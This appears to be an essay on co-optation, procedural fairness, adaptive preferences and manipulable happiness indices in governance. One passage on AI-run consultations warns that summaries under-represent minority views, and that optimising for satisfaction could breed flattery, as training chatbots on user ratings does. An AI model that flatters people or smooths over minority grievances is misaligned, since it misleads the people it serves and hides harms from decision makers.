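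Rents can also keep a deputy loyal after the original bargain. *Corruption and Cooptation in Autocracy* argues that deputies who use office to enrich themselves miss more votes and sponsor fewer bills. They also leave evidence of wrongdoing that the regime can use against them, which gives them a reason to vote its way. If the paper is right, their constituents lose both a protest leader and a representative who does the job.

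Co-opted parties sometimes rebel. Armstrong, Reuter and Robertson found in *Getting the Opposition Together* that Russia's tolerated opposition parties were most likely to protest alongside excluded groups over issues of fundamental importance to their own supporters. A leader who stays silent on such an issue may lose the supporters who made him worth co-opting. When the government proposed raising the pension age in 2018, 41 of the 42 Communist deputies voted against the bill in its second reading, and the party helped organize mass protests.

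According to FES (2025), a German political foundation, the Communists still hold seats in every regional assembly except Ingushetia's but have a majority in none. Ridl's *How Russian Parties Are Preparing for the State Duma Elections* describes their criticism as extremely cautious and reports that the party expelled 16 members in one far-eastern region in 2024. It seems co-opted leaders can do some of the regime's policing.

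The regime also uses force, so it is hard to attribute this caution to the posts. In the Altai region, the Communists won 31% of the vote in 2021, just behind the ruling party's 33%. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Clamps Down on Communists Ahead of State Duma Elections* (2026) reports that redistricting then eliminated the local Communist leader's constituency. According to Meduza's *Gerrymandering a la russe* (2026), the authorities detained three lawmakers there between November 2025 and May 2026, along with party officials and aides. Politicians who have seen colleagues detained may keep quiet whatever posts they hold.

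Representatives in an authoritarian legislature may also represent their constituents to some extent. Rory Truex, in *Making Autocracy Work* (2016), found that deputies to China's National People's Congress tended to reflect their constituents' views on everyday matters but avoided political reform. This is better evidence that deputies ask for things than that they obtain them. Seats also benefit deputies financially. In an earlier study, Truex estimated that having a chief executive in the Congress raised a company's yearly stock returns by about 1.5 percentage points. A deputy may therefore profit from the seat and help get a road built at home, while residents with a grievance against the Party have nobody to raise it.

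### More participation, similar projects

Observational studies like these can't easily separate the effect of being included from the effect of better policy. An Indonesian experiment, reported in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken 2010), comes closer. It covered 49 villages that were preparing to apply for small infrastructure projects under a national programme that the World Bank helped finance. Each village proposed one general project and one chosen by women. Villages normally made these choices at meetings, which about 48 people attended out of an average population of 2,200. Olken randomly assigned 17 villages to hold plebiscites instead, in which every adult could vote, and turnout averaged 79%.

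The plebiscites did not change the general type of project villages chose, such as a road or an irrigation system. They shifted some projects to different parts of the village, and the women's projects went to poorer hamlets more often. But villagers' opinions changed far more. The share who said the chosen project matched their wishes rose by 21 percentage points, and the share satisfied with the programme rose by 13 points.

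Most of this increase seems to have come from the vote itself. When Olken adjusted for the type of project, its location and whether it was the respondent's favourite, the effect on overall satisfaction fell only from 0.103 to 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the women's project, on which only women voted, only women became more satisfied. Villagers did not rate the president or the village head any higher, so the vote had not simply improved their view of government in general.

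Olken surveyed the villagers before the programme decided which projects to fund. It funded 12 general projects and 11 women's projects. Two villages received both, so 28 of the 49 villages got nothing. An agency judged on a survey taken right after the vote could therefore look successful without building anything. The study doesn't show whether people were still satisfied once they knew no money was coming.

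The plebiscites did give villagers a real choice, because the winning project became the village's proposal. The vote redressed the grievance of villagers who resented leaving that choice to a few dozen people at a meeting, but it alone did nothing for a villager whose complaint was that the road flooded every year.

### Trusting a decision that nobody could change

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment in which 181 American online workers voted on three proposals, such as raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. The researchers fixed the outcomes so that every participant lost all three votes. They wanted to study *losers' consent*, the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a decision as legitimate.

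About half the participants saw a display of other people's predicted positions. They had to open three profiles of people with differing views, where they could read about those people's experiences and hear recordings of them. Compared with participants who saw no display, they trusted the decisions more (by 0.71 standard deviations) and felt they understood them better (0.77). They were also somewhat more willing to abide by the decisions (0.34), though that estimate is less certain. Their support for the proposals did not measurably change.

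The recordings came from real people, but the researchers had selected the crowd to match the fixed result. Supporters and opponents of the $30 wage each saw a crowd that leaned against their view, and came away believing that most people disagreed with them. The display increased people's trust in the process, even though it deserved less trust than they gave it. One participant who had not seen the display correctly suspected that the process was "rigged".

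Some participants also gave a 45-minute interview to an AI system before voting. The interview made them feel more heard, but the display then raised their trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.71 without it. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants had become more invested and so reacted worse to losing. If that is right, a resident with solvent in her well may be harder to reconcile to a decision than someone voting in a paid study. Each group had fewer than 50 people, and participants answered immediately afterwards about decisions that would never affect them.

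### Is fair procedure owed to people, or does it buy their consent?

Someone who thinks people are owed a fair procedure can welcome Olken's result. Villagers have a claim to help choose their road even if they would have got the same one anyway. When they lose a fair vote, they also have a reason to accept the decision, one they would not have if an official had simply announced it.

Holding a hearing costs less than laying a water pipe, so if people who feel heard complain less, an official with a complaints target will hold hearings whether or not anything can come of them. Residents may still be owed a hearing, even when the official grants it only to quiet them.

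Experiments can't settle what people are owed, but they can show whether people got the procedure they thought they were getting. Researchers could show all participants the same display and have them all lose, but let the votes count for only half of the participants. If both groups trusted the decision equally, their trust would be little evidence that it was fair. Researchers could also explain afterwards exactly how the decision was made and ask again. People should be more likely to still accept the decision after the explanation if the process was fair than if it was fixed.

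The most useful evidence about a real institution such as the Water Users' Panel is what happened when its members wanted something the authority did not. If the authority has rejected every costly recommendation for ten years, the panel probably has no power. But counting rejections could mislead, because the authority may drop bad plans before the panel can object to them, or the panel may make poor recommendations. One would have to read the recommendations and the authority's reasons for rejecting them.

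### When software does the listening

Citizens' assemblies usually have between 50 and 200 members, partly because of the cost of venues, facilitators and payments. AI has already made some of this work cheaper. Fulay and colleagues' system conducted more than 90 long interviews in two days. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* argues that software can prompt people to reflect, summarize thousands of comments and moderate discussions at little extra cost per participant.

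AI can also mediate. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) had a model draft group statements from participants' opinions and revise them after criticism. Participants' views moved closer together, and they preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators. Such agreement may help a town decide what to ask for, but the researchers did not test whether a government would grant it.

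Automated consultation can also be inaccurate. Fulay and colleagues' model predicted participants' positions correctly 82% of the time. With a similar error rate, a model would get the positions of 1,800 households wrong in a town of 10,000. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* warns that AI summaries often under-represent minority views. If 50 households on one street have the worst water, a summary of what most residents think could leave them out. The paper also notes that people may prefer being validated to being challenged, so scoring consultations by participants' satisfaction could encourage the same flattery as training chatbots on users' ratings.

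The idea that governments will use AI to co-opt people one at a time is conjecture, but it is easy to imagine how they could. The Russian government bargains with opposition leaders, but software could bargain with each of their supporters. It might offer one household a voucher and another a seat on a panel, and use the replies to estimate what each would accept. Chinese officials worked this out more laboriously when they paid petitioners to stop. The experiments on AI persuasion did not test this kind of bargaining.

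AI seems more likely to change relative prices. It reduces the cost of hearing complaints much more than the cost of laying pipes, which gives an authority with a complaints target more reason to listen and do nothing else. The same software could instead help the authority find the worst wells and tell each resident what happened to her suggestion. Participants in Fulay and colleagues' study asked to see who had voted for what, to know why a proposal had failed and to be able to vote again. Software could provide the information cheaply, but a second vote would be useful only if the authority were prepared to change its decision.

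## Can people be content and still be wronged?

Residents who keep losing votes about their wells may go on asking for pipes, or may stop wanting them. Suppose that twenty years later the wells still contain solvent, but the whole town has stopped minding. People joke about the water's colour, nobody complains, and nearly everyone tells interviewers that the authority does a good job.

A short argument explains why the residents' satisfaction doesn't clear the authority:

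1. Good government serves people's interests.
2. People can become more satisfied because their wants shrink to fit poor options.
3. A rise in satisfaction that happens in this way does not serve their interests.
4. Therefore, a rise in satisfaction does not by itself show that a government is good.

The conclusion is modest, since satisfaction can still count as evidence alongside something like a water test. Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Someone who thinks serving people's interests just means giving them what they want has to say this town is well governed, because its residents have everything they want.

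### Four accounts of adaptive preference

Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, gave such wants their usual name, *adaptive preferences*. His title comes from the fable of a starving fox who cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour. The fable is a slightly imperfect example, as Richard Holton notes in his preface to the 2016 edition, because the fox is mistaken about the grapes. A fox who stopped wanting grapes would make no mistake, and his desires would match what he had. For Elster, the fault lies in how they came to match. A causal process that Elster calls a drive changed the fox's wants "behind his back" to fit what he could get. Stoics and Buddhists also try to want less, but they do it on purpose, and such *character planning* can be perfectly rational.

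Elster criticizes the utilitarian rule of satisfying people's wants. In the book's title chapter, he asks why wants should decide between options that have already shaped them. Under the rule, the fox loses nothing when he is denied the grapes because he thinks they are sour, but he thinks so only because he expects never to have them. The rule also gives no guidance if wants adapt without limit. If residents will be equally satisfied in ten years with or without pipes, the rule gives the authority no reason to pay for them.

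The chapter opens with La Fontaine's version of the fable, which ends by asking whether what the fox did was better than complaining. It may have been, just as a resident who has accepted the water probably sleeps better than a neighbour who hasn't. The third premise is therefore safest when it concerns only the particular interest at stake, in this case water that doesn't make people ill.

The economist Amartya Sen (1987) argues in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* that contentment can hide deprivation. Deprived people may be used to inequality, unaware that it could change, or resigned to it. Enjoying small comforts and wanting only what seems possible can spare them disappointment, but any measure based on happiness or desire will then understate what they lack. Sen looks instead at *capabilities*, meaning what a person is able to do and be, such as eating well, avoiding preventable illness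 and appearing in public without shame. He also uses evidence about survival, which doesn't depend on whether any woman complained. India had about 93 women for every 100 men, and at the average African ratio it would have had about 30 million more women, though Sen describes this comparison as crude.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum turned this approach into a standard for governments by listing capabilities they should secure for everyone, including bodily health and control over one's surroundings. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes malnourished women in a dry part of southern India whose village had no reliable clean water. They had not protested about it until a government programme encouraged them to examine their situation. The programme made them more discontented, although their water was no worse than before, and they began asking local officials for clean water,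 electricity and a health visitor.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader counts a preference as adaptive in the troubling sense if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and the person might well revise it after reflection and some experience of better conditions.

*Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* applies these ideas to young people who turned down higher education. It contrasts Elster's interest in rationalization with Sen's and Nussbaum's interest in self-abnegation. A resident without piped water is rationalizing if she decides that clean water would taste of nothing, but she is giving up her own claim if she thinks that people like her shouldn't expect pipes.

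### Monk, wheelchair user, cleaner and town

A monk's choice of poverty as an adult is acceptable under all four accounts, because he planned his character, could leave and eat well, and formed his wants in decent conditions. Bovens adds in *Sour grapes and character planning* that a person's preferences are coherent after character planning but not after sour grapes. For example, a resident's preferences are inconsistent if she says she likes her well water but would pay extra for a house on the ridge, where the wells are clean.

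The monk is a harder case if his parents gave him to the monastery at age six because they could not feed him. Sen and Nussbaum would ask whether he is really able to leave. Elster would need to know what happened in the monk's mind, which the monk may be unable to report.

Suppose a woman loses the use of her legs and two years later is as satisfied with her life as before. She may have found new work and friends, and discovered that life in a wheelchair is better than she had feared. Her contentment would then be better informed than other people's pity, and it would be insulting to treat it as a symptom. But even if she is right that her life is good, she still has a claim to get into the city's library, and the city should build a ramp if there isn't one.

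A theory of defective preferences can miss some people who are content and wronged. An employer who pays a cleaner 20% less than the men who do the same job wrongs her, even if she expects nothing better. But if she can live decently on her wages, her low expectations may not conflict with basic flourishing, so Khader's definition might not cover them. Nussbaum's list covers this case more directly because it includes the right to seek work on an equal basis with others.

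The town that no longer minds its wells is the hardest case for Elster. Each resident may have concluded that the pipes would never come and deliberately trained herself not to care. She would then have planned her character much as the monk did, without any unconscious drive changing her wants, but the solvent would be just as toxic. Elster could answer that he was asking which wants should guide social choices, not whether anyone owes the residents a water pipe. Sen and Nussbaum can object to the water whatever residents think of it. Khader would ask whether residents would go back to the wells after a year with clean taps.

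### Underpaid and satisfied

Research on women's pay shows that people can often be at a disadvantage without feeling aggrieved. From interviews with more than 400 working women, working men and housewives, Crosby (1982) concluded that felt grievances depend directly on what people want and feel entitled to. Gilbert, in *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them*, describes two studies that Crosby led in the 1980s, covering 182 men and 163 women of similar age, education, training and occupational level. The women earned significantly less on average, and most considered sex discrimination a serious social problem. Yet only 13 of them (8%) felt that they and women in general were getting less than they should, while the rest thought of themselves as exceptions.

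Wronged people can be content partly for emotional reasons, since they like to think that the world is fair and their colleagues are decent. Their contentment also depends on whom they compare themselves with. Women who compared themselves with men in their field felt the discrimination against them, while those who compared themselves with other women were satisfied.

The layout of the evidence also affected whether people noticed discrimination. Researchers gave students salary and performance data for an invented company that discriminated in all ten departments. Students who saw everything in one table were much more likely to notice the discrimination than those who saw one department at a time. A water authority could exploit this by sending each household its own test result and never publishing a map, so that nobody noticed that the worst wells were all in the poorest streets.

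Most of the women in Crosby's studies may have wanted fair pay as much as anyone and wrongly believed that they had it. They did not have adaptive preferences in Elster's sense. Mistaken beliefs are easier to correct than lowered desires, because showing people a pay table may be enough.

In 1997 the economist Andrew Clark found that British women reported higher job satisfaction than men, despite generally having worse jobs. The leading explanation is that women expected less. Suppose satisfaction depended only on the difference between a worker's pay and the pay she expected. A woman who earns 80 and expected 75 would be more satisfied than a man who earns 100 and expected 105. Her employer could raise her satisfaction by 5 more either by paying her 85 or by getting her to expect 70.

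Clark predicted that the gap would disappear as women's position improved. *The contented Australian female worker* (2024) describes later evidence as supporting him. In *Gender inequality and the gender-job satisfaction paradox in Europe*, Perugini and Vladisavljević (2019) compared 83,555 employees in 32 countries, each matched with someone of the other sex who had a similar job, pay band, age and education. The gap was smaller among women who had grown up in more equal settings. In typically male occupations, women were less satisfied than men.

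This fits Clark's explanation, but the data come from a single year, so the researchers could not track changes in anyone's expectations. Women in unequal societies may instead learn to care more about flexible hours or friendly colleagues. That would also be a kind of adaptation, but it would change what women value rather than how much they expect.

*Household Decisions and the Gender Gap in Job Satisfaction* (2024) argues that when couples make rational decisions together, the woman can end up with a more satisfying but worse-paid job, even if her preferences and expectations are the same as a man's. Her satisfaction would then be a real benefit that doesn't depend on her having adapted to lower pay. She could still have a grievance if the couple chose this arrangement because employers pay women less.

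### Objections

All preferences adapt to something. A girl who will never be tall enough to play professional basketball may take up the violin and come to love it, and nobody needs to pity her. Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few writers on the subject would dismiss adaptive preferences altogether. Bruckner (2009) argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* that many of those other philosophers have called irrational are fully rational and worth pursuing. He separates the good ones from the bad by how the person who holds them appraises them. The violinist would endorse her love of music, but a resident who realized that she had stopped caring about the solvent only after her third failed petition might not endorse her indifference.

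Bruckner's test respects people's judgment, but their judgment may have adapted too. Sen describes how the "underdog" comes to accept an unequal order as legitimate, and someone who has accepted it may well approve of her own modest wants. The test is more reliable when people know the facts and have seen an alternative, but long deprivation can prevent both.

Dale Dorsey argues that if adaptive preferences are a problem, it can't be because they are adaptive. The example of the town supports him. Suppose a newcomer has never cared what she drinks, so her indifference isn't an adaptation. The solvent harms her as much as it harms her neighbours, and the authority owes her clean water for the same reason. Adaptation doesn't create the wrong, but it explains why people the authority has wronged may be content. Officials therefore can't treat contentment as proof of redress. Dorsey's objection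 doesn't defeat the argument in premises, which requires only that wants can shrink, not a theory of which wants are defective.

Critics also worry that the idea of adaptive preferences could be used to justify paternalism. If officials can dismiss people's contentment as adaptation, they could just as easily dismiss people's anger as the work of agitators. But the argument is only that contentment doesn't prove good government, which doesn't justify forcing a different life on anyone. Nussbaum wants governments to secure capabilities and leave people free not to use them, so a household with a clean tap could keep drinking from its well.

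That answer works better for compulsion than for spending. The pipes would take most of the authority's budget, and residents who don't mind the water might sincerely prefer a school. If the authority tells them about the solvent, listens to their reasons and lays the pipes anyway, it overrules them to some extent. Its best defense would be that the town's children had no say in what they drink.

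Finally, some people who look resigned are choosing sensibly among bad options. The cleaner may say she is happy with her pay, even though she wants more, because her employer would sack her if she asked for it. Calling her preferences deformed would be insulting and would suggest the wrong remedy, because she needs a union or a better employer rather than help in wanting more.

### When the party that gains produces the contentment

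A lender who forgets about a loan may be content, but the borrower still owes him the money. The debt ends if the lender knowingly forgives it. If the borrower instead drugs the lender to make him forget the loan, the drugging is a wrong in addition to the unpaid debt, and it would still be wrong even if the borrower later repaid everything.

An authority can do something similar to a town. Suppose that for ten years it pays for radio comedies that ridicule people who complain about the water, and for school lessons about how hardy the locals are. Residents stop being bothered by the solvent in their wells. The authority still owes them clean water, just as it would if they had got used to the solvent on their own. But it has also changed their attitudes so that they would not claim what it owed them, and this saved it the price of the pipes. This is a separate wrong, and it makes the original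 one harder to correct, because residents who don't mind the water won't press anyone to clean it.

An authority that made residents indifferent to pipes also can't use their indifference as an excuse for not providing them. If residents had lost interest on their own, it could argue, though not very convincingly, that nobody wanted pipes. Elster objects to justifying the fox's exclusion from the grapes by his dislike of them, and this objection is stronger if whoever keeps the grapes taught the fox to dislike them.

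Deliberately influencing people and benefiting from it is not always wrong. A hospice nurse earns her living partly by helping patients accept that they are dying. The patients know what she is doing, and nobody is withholding a cure they are entitled to. But suppose a surgeon botches an operation, and the hospital sends a counsellor to help the patient accept his injury before he thinks of suing. The counsellor may be as kind as the nurse, but the hospital is trying to avoid paying what it owes. The patient is in much the same position as the swindled man whom Goffman's confidence tricksters consoled.

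An authority might also arrive at the radio comedies by trial and error, without intending to change anyone's mind. But once its officials learn why complaints fell and keep the comedies on the air, they are choosing to benefit from their effect on listeners.

The two wrongs call for different remedies. Installing pipes and compensating residents for the years without them would redress the grievance about the water. The authority would also have to admit what it did to residents' opinions. Otherwise, they may be grateful for the clean water but still believe they never needed it.

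## What happens when happiness becomes an official target?

The town whose residents stopped minding their contaminated wells would score well in a survey of life satisfaction. Several governments now run such surveys, and the risk of pacification depends on how they use the results.

A government can use wellbeing data to inform itself, for example by learning that people in one valley are unusually unhappy. It can also appraise policies, by estimating how much a clinic or a bus route would raise satisfaction before deciding whether to fund it, or judge officials, for example by promoting the head of a water authority when local satisfaction rises. Nobody gains much by distorting a survey used only for information. Officials who appraise policies may pick flattering estimates, but these usually come from earlier studies of other people. An official whose career depends on this year's answers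 has a reason to influence the people who give them.

### Bhutan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom

Bhutan's constitution requires the state to promote conditions that let people pursue Gross National Happiness. The index that measures it has 33 indicators in nine equally weighted domains: psychological wellbeing, health, education, living standards, governance, community, culture, time use and the environment. Each indicator has a threshold for what is sufficient, such as six years of schooling. A person who reaches the thresholds on at least 66% of the indicators, by weight, counts as happy. The index is

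1 − (share of people not yet happy × average share of indicators on which they fall short)

In the 2022 survey, about 52% of people were not yet happy, and they fell short on about 42% of the indicators. The score is therefore 1 − 0.52 × 0.42, or roughly 0.78. Life satisfaction carries less than 4% of the total weight, so a campaign that made people satisfied with bad water would barely change the score. However, several other indicators also depend on what people report.

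Bhutan's Gross National Happiness survey covers only residents, so it leaves out the more than 100,000 Nepali-speaking Bhutanese who fled or were expelled in the early 1990s. The expulsions came long before the index and so were not meant to improve it, but because of them the average excludes some of the people with the gravest grievances against the state.

New Zealand presented its first "wellbeing budget" in 2019. Ministers had to explain how their spending bids would affect wellbeing, and the government prioritized areas such as mental health and child poverty. They used a broad set of indicators, with no single score to maximize. The coalition that took office in late 2023 dropped the label and called its 2025 budget the "Growth Budget".

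Since 2011, the United Kingdom's Office for National Statistics has asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how satisfied they are with their lives, how worthwhile they find what they do, how happy they were yesterday and how anxious they were yesterday. The Treasury lets departments use life satisfaction to appraise spending. HM Treasury confirmed in a written answer, *Fiscal Policy* (2025), that it uses wellbeing metrics itself, but an MP complained in Hansard's *National Wellbeing Indicators* (2026) that the government uses them "sporadically at best". When another MP asked the Chancellor in June 2026 whether she would update the wellbeing guidance, she offered him a meeting with a minister but did not commit to updating it (Hansard, 2026).

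There is no public sign that any of these countries promotes or dismisses officials based on a happiness score, though Beijing comes closer with its hotline ratings.

### What a WELLBY counts

The British method uses a unit called the *WELLBY*, or wellbeing-adjusted life year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) defines it as a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. The Treasury values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. It based the bottom of the range on the value it already gave a year of healthy life, and the top on research into what people would pay for greater satisfaction.

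Suppose that clean water raises life satisfaction by an average of 0.1 points among 100,000 people for a year. The gain is 0.1 × 100,000 × 1 = 10,000 WELLBYs, which at £13,000 each is worth £130 million. Suppose instead that a publicity campaign persuades the same people that brown water is normal and that they are lucky to have wells. If their satisfaction rises by the same amount for a year, the campaign's benefit is also valued at £130 million. If the pipes cost £100 million and the campaign costs £1 million, the ratio of benefits to costs is 1.3 for the pipes and 130 for the campaign.

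The pipes may score even worse over time. People get used to many improvements, and the Treasury tells officials to allow for this. If satisfaction returned to its old level after a year, the pipes would add no more WELLBYs, even while they still delivered clean water. Bad water might be an exception, since the Treasury cites research in which people adapted little to noise and to situations that regularly drew their attention. But in a town that has already stopped minding bad water, pipes might produce hardly any WELLBYs. Officials would have to count the pipes' main benefit as better health, which they can value separately.

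### What British guidance excludes

The main chapters of the 2021 guidance contain no rule against counting a gain that comes from lower expectations. They set strict tests for whether a policy caused a gain, and rate randomized trials most highly. But a trial of the campaign could pass those tests, because they concern whether the campaign raised satisfaction, not how.

The Treasury notes that perceived fairness and "communication of expectations" could matter as much as a policy's outcome. That is sensible when a hospital tells patients honestly how long they will wait. The Treasury also explains in its guidance that many analysts prefer life satisfaction to measures of mood, partly because people answer by comparing their lives with their aspirations. Lowering people's aspirations therefore raises the score.

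The general rules on public spending in HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) offer better protection. Under these rules, an option that does not meet a proposal's objectives cannot be value for money, whatever its ratio of benefits to costs. If ministers set the objective of bringing solvent below the safe limit by 2030, officials have to drop the campaign before they compare any figures. Officials can keep considering it if the objective is to improve wellbeing in the region.

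Officials must also weigh harms that they cannot express in money, and a conscientious one would point out that the campaign leaves solvent in the water. The rules forbid them to judge value for money by a single figure. But HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) found that decision makers were still putting too much emphasis on benefit-cost ratios, so a ratio of 130 would be hard to ignore.

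Some gains in happiness that come from a change of outlook should still count, though. Therapy for depression changes how people see their lives, sometimes permanently, and a patient who recovers has not been deprived of anything.

### How a government could manipulate the index

Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer, two economists who helped build the study of happiness, argue in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2008) that governments should not maximize it. They accept that surveys are a useful measure of wellbeing and admit to being "euphoric" about the field's progress, but they object to what happens once a government adopts average happiness as its goal.

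*Subjective Well-Being and Policy* (Frey and Gallus, 2013) describes how a government can manipulate measured happiness. It can influence the news people hear before being surveyed, or rearrange the questions, since their order affects the answers. It can leave out prisoners, follow up with non-respondents only in prosperous areas, and discard very low scores as insincere. If the result is still poor, it can switch to a different official measure of happiness.

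Even a small change in who is surveyed can raise the average. Suppose 1,000 people answer a survey and their average score is 7.0. If the government leaves out 50 people in hostels whose average is 5, the average rises to 7.1 without any change in people's lives. That increase is as large as the gain from clean water in the example above.

Citizens can distort the index too. Frey and Gallus expect people who oppose the government to report less happiness than they feel, and its supporters to report more, because lying carries no penalty and nobody can check their answers. If one respondent in ten lowered their score by one point in protest, the average would fall by 0.1. This is a prediction based on incentives, and Frey and Gallus don't measure how many people would misreport.

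### Patients or participants

These critics would object even if the government measured happiness honestly. In a separate paper on happiness and public choice, Frey and Stutzer write that maximizing happiness leaves citizens "reduced to metric stations". They report how they feel, and the government decides what to do about it. In a democracy, citizens can also argue about policy and replace the government. Frey and Gallus compare a government that maximizes happiness to a benevolent dictator who imposes the right policy from above.

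Frey and Stutzer would rather use happiness research to improve how people express what they want than make happiness an official target. Stutzer, writing alone, adds that the way a government makes decisions affects wellbeing directly. Evidence from Indonesian villagers who voted on their projects supports this claim, though a government that maximized satisfaction might hold the vote without building the project.

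*Political economy of happiness* (2022) argues that happiness research can benefit citizens only if political parties compete. An opposition party has a strong incentive to expose a doctored survey. But elections also give the government more reason to want contented voters. According to Hansard, an MP told the Commons in June 2026 that wellbeing had predicted election results across Europe better than traditional economic measures. If voters act on how they feel, a government will win few votes by falsifying the average, but it might win votes with a campaign that makes people content with less.

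### Does a seven always mean the same thing?

Even if everybody were honest, survey answers might not show that one group is happier on average than another, because they rank people by happiness without measuring the distances between them. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang examine when such comparisons are possible in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019).

Suppose everyone in one town is "pretty happy", while in another town half are "very happy" and half "not too happy". Scoring the answers 1, 2 and 3 gives both towns an average of 2. But if the very happy people are ecstatic and should score 5, the divided town averages 3. If instead the unhappy people are desperate and should score −2, it averages 0.5. We can't tell from the answers which scoring is right, so we can't tell which town is happier on average. Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known areas of happiness research, including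 the effects of income and unemployment, and found they could reverse the standard result in each by stretching the scale in ways they considered plausible.

The WELLBY relies on a disputed assumption. HM Treasury acknowledges that wellbeing studies typically treat a move from 3 to 4 as worth the same as a move from 7 to 8, and a one-point change as worth the same to everybody. If clean water mainly helps miserable people with the worst wells, and a campaign mainly cheers up people who were already fairly content, the two could produce equal WELLBYs but very unequal benefits.

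People may also change how they use the scale. Peter Ubel and colleagues (2005) found that older Americans rated their health lower when the top of the scale meant perfect health for a 20-year-old than when it meant just "perfect health". Many had apparently been lowering the standard to suit their age. Mark Fabian (2022) calls a similar change in life-satisfaction surveys "scale norming" and argues that it undermines the use of the data to measure welfare.

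This matters for pacification because a resident's answer could rise from 6 to 7 even though her water is no better and she feels no more content. If ten years of publicity have lowered her idea of the best possible life, she would place her own life closer to the top of the scale.

The criticism has limits. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022) found that people's numerical ratings of their feelings predicted whether they later left a job, a partner or a neighbourhood, and that the relationship was nearly linear. That would be surprising if the gaps between points on the scale were very uneven. The finding supports comparing ratings under ordinary conditions more than it supports comparing them after a government has set out to change them.

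### The case for measuring happiness anyway

The economist Richard Layard, whom Frey and Stutzer quote, wrote in *Happiness* (2005) that governments need an overall objective and that it should be human happiness. He argued that appeals to freedom or kindness do little to settle how to treat criminals or relieve traffic.

The strongest support for this view comes from harms that don't show up in income figures. HM Treasury guidance uses an estimate that being out of work lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points on top of the effect of lost pay. At £13,000 a point, that comes to £5,980 a year, which an appraisal based on wages alone would leave out. The same guidance describes a study for Anglian Water that linked flood records to survey answers and found that sewage inside the home lowered residents' life satisfaction by about half a point. The WELLBY method valued the damage at about £145,000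 per property, compared with £101,500 from a survey of customers about hypothetical flood risks. Flooded homes may have differed from others in ways the study did not account for, and the two methods do not measure quite the same thing, but the company clearly learned something from people who had been through a flood.

Satisfaction can also fall while an economy grows. In the years before the 2011 uprisings, income per person rose in Egypt and Tunisia, but Gallup's surveys recorded steep declines in the share of people who rated their lives highly. A government that tracked only national income would have missed these declines.

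Defenders can also answer that officials game every important statistic. Frey and Gallus themselves note that governments have moved debts to outside bodies, left the long-term unemployed out of unemployment counts and, in Argentina, tampered with inflation figures. Yet nobody concludes that a country should stop measuring inflation. Frey and Gallus reply that happiness is easier to falsify because it can't be checked against an observable fact, the way an outsider can check inflation figures against grocery prices in Buenos Aires. Outsiders can still run their own happiness surveys, as Gallup does, and a large gap between their results and the official ones would be suspicious. But a rival survey is much better at detecting false records than at detecting a campaign that has changed everyone's answers.

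Both sides can accept much of this. Frey and Gallus recommend using many indicators, partly because a government will find it harder to manipulate them all. Bhutan and New Zealand have both used many indicators, in different ways.

### Has anyone manipulated a happiness index?

There is little evidence that officials have falsified happiness data. Frey and Gallus describe what a government could do, but their real cases all concern economic figures. There seems to be no well-documented case involving a national happiness index in Bhutan, New Zealand or the United Kingdom.

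The nearest example is a survey of prosperity. In 2009, Chinese newspapers reported that local officials in Nantong, Jiangsu province, had given residents model answers to learn before a telephone poll on whether the area had become "moderately prosperous". The answers included how much income to claim. The officials wanted to pass an assessment, and coaching residents was a quicker way to do so than raising their incomes.

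The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because few governments have given officials much to gain from a happiness score. It suggests that collecting the data, and even using them in appraisals, has not so far led to obvious fraud, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if a ministry's budget or a governor's promotion depended on the next survey. It also doesn't cover persuasion, which could raise the score without anyone falsifying answers.

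## What does a government stop knowing when people stop complaining?

A complaint about a contaminated well counts against the official responsible, but it may also be how the government first learns that the well is contaminated. When officials stop people from complaining by persuading them, wearing them down or frightening them, the officials' figures improve but the government loses a source of information.

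### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked how an organization finds out that it is getting worse. Its customers or members can leave (*exit*) or stay and complain (*voice*). Managers can see exit in falling sales or membership, but they can't tell from it what went wrong. They can learn that from complaints, though complaining usually takes more effort than leaving. *Loyalty*, an attachment to the organization, keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives them time to complain and the organization time to improve.

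Complaints can weaken when people leave, because those who care most about quality are often the first to go and would have complained the loudest. In Hirschman's example, the Nigerian railway's most dissatisfied customers switched to lorries, and the railway could ignore the lost fares because it could draw on public money.

The same could happen in the town where bad water harms 10,000 households and 500 complain. Suppose 400 of the complaints come from 800 well-off households, which then move away. Complaints fall by 80%, but the number of harmed households falls by only 8%. An authority funded by water bills would notice the lost income, while one scored on complaints would seem to have improved.

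### What a smaller count can still show

A small count is also less precise. If households complain independently of one another, the random variation in a yearly count is about the square root of the expected number. For 500 expected complaints that is about 22, or 4.5%, and for 50 it is about 7, or 14%.

Suppose the water gets worse and complaints rise by a fifth as a result. A rise from 500 to 600 a year would stand out, because the count would otherwise fall between about 456 and 544 in 19 years out of 20. A rise from 50 to 60 could easily be chance, since a count that averages 50 normally varies between about 36 and 64. If those 50 complaints come from ten similar neighbourhoods, each has about five, with a random error of about 45%, so the authority can hardly tell which neighbourhood has the worst wells.

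The authority could reduce this error by adding up several years of complaints, but that wouldn't help if *v*, the share of aggrieved households who speak, had changed by an unknown amount. Even 500 complaints could come from 5,000 aggrieved households of which 10% complain, or from 10,000 of which 5% do. An authority that has spent the year discouraging complaints has changed *v* without knowing by how much. If it has mostly discouraged people who can't take a morning off work, it may also send its engineers to the wrong streets when it relies on the remaining complaints.

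### What fear hides from a ruler

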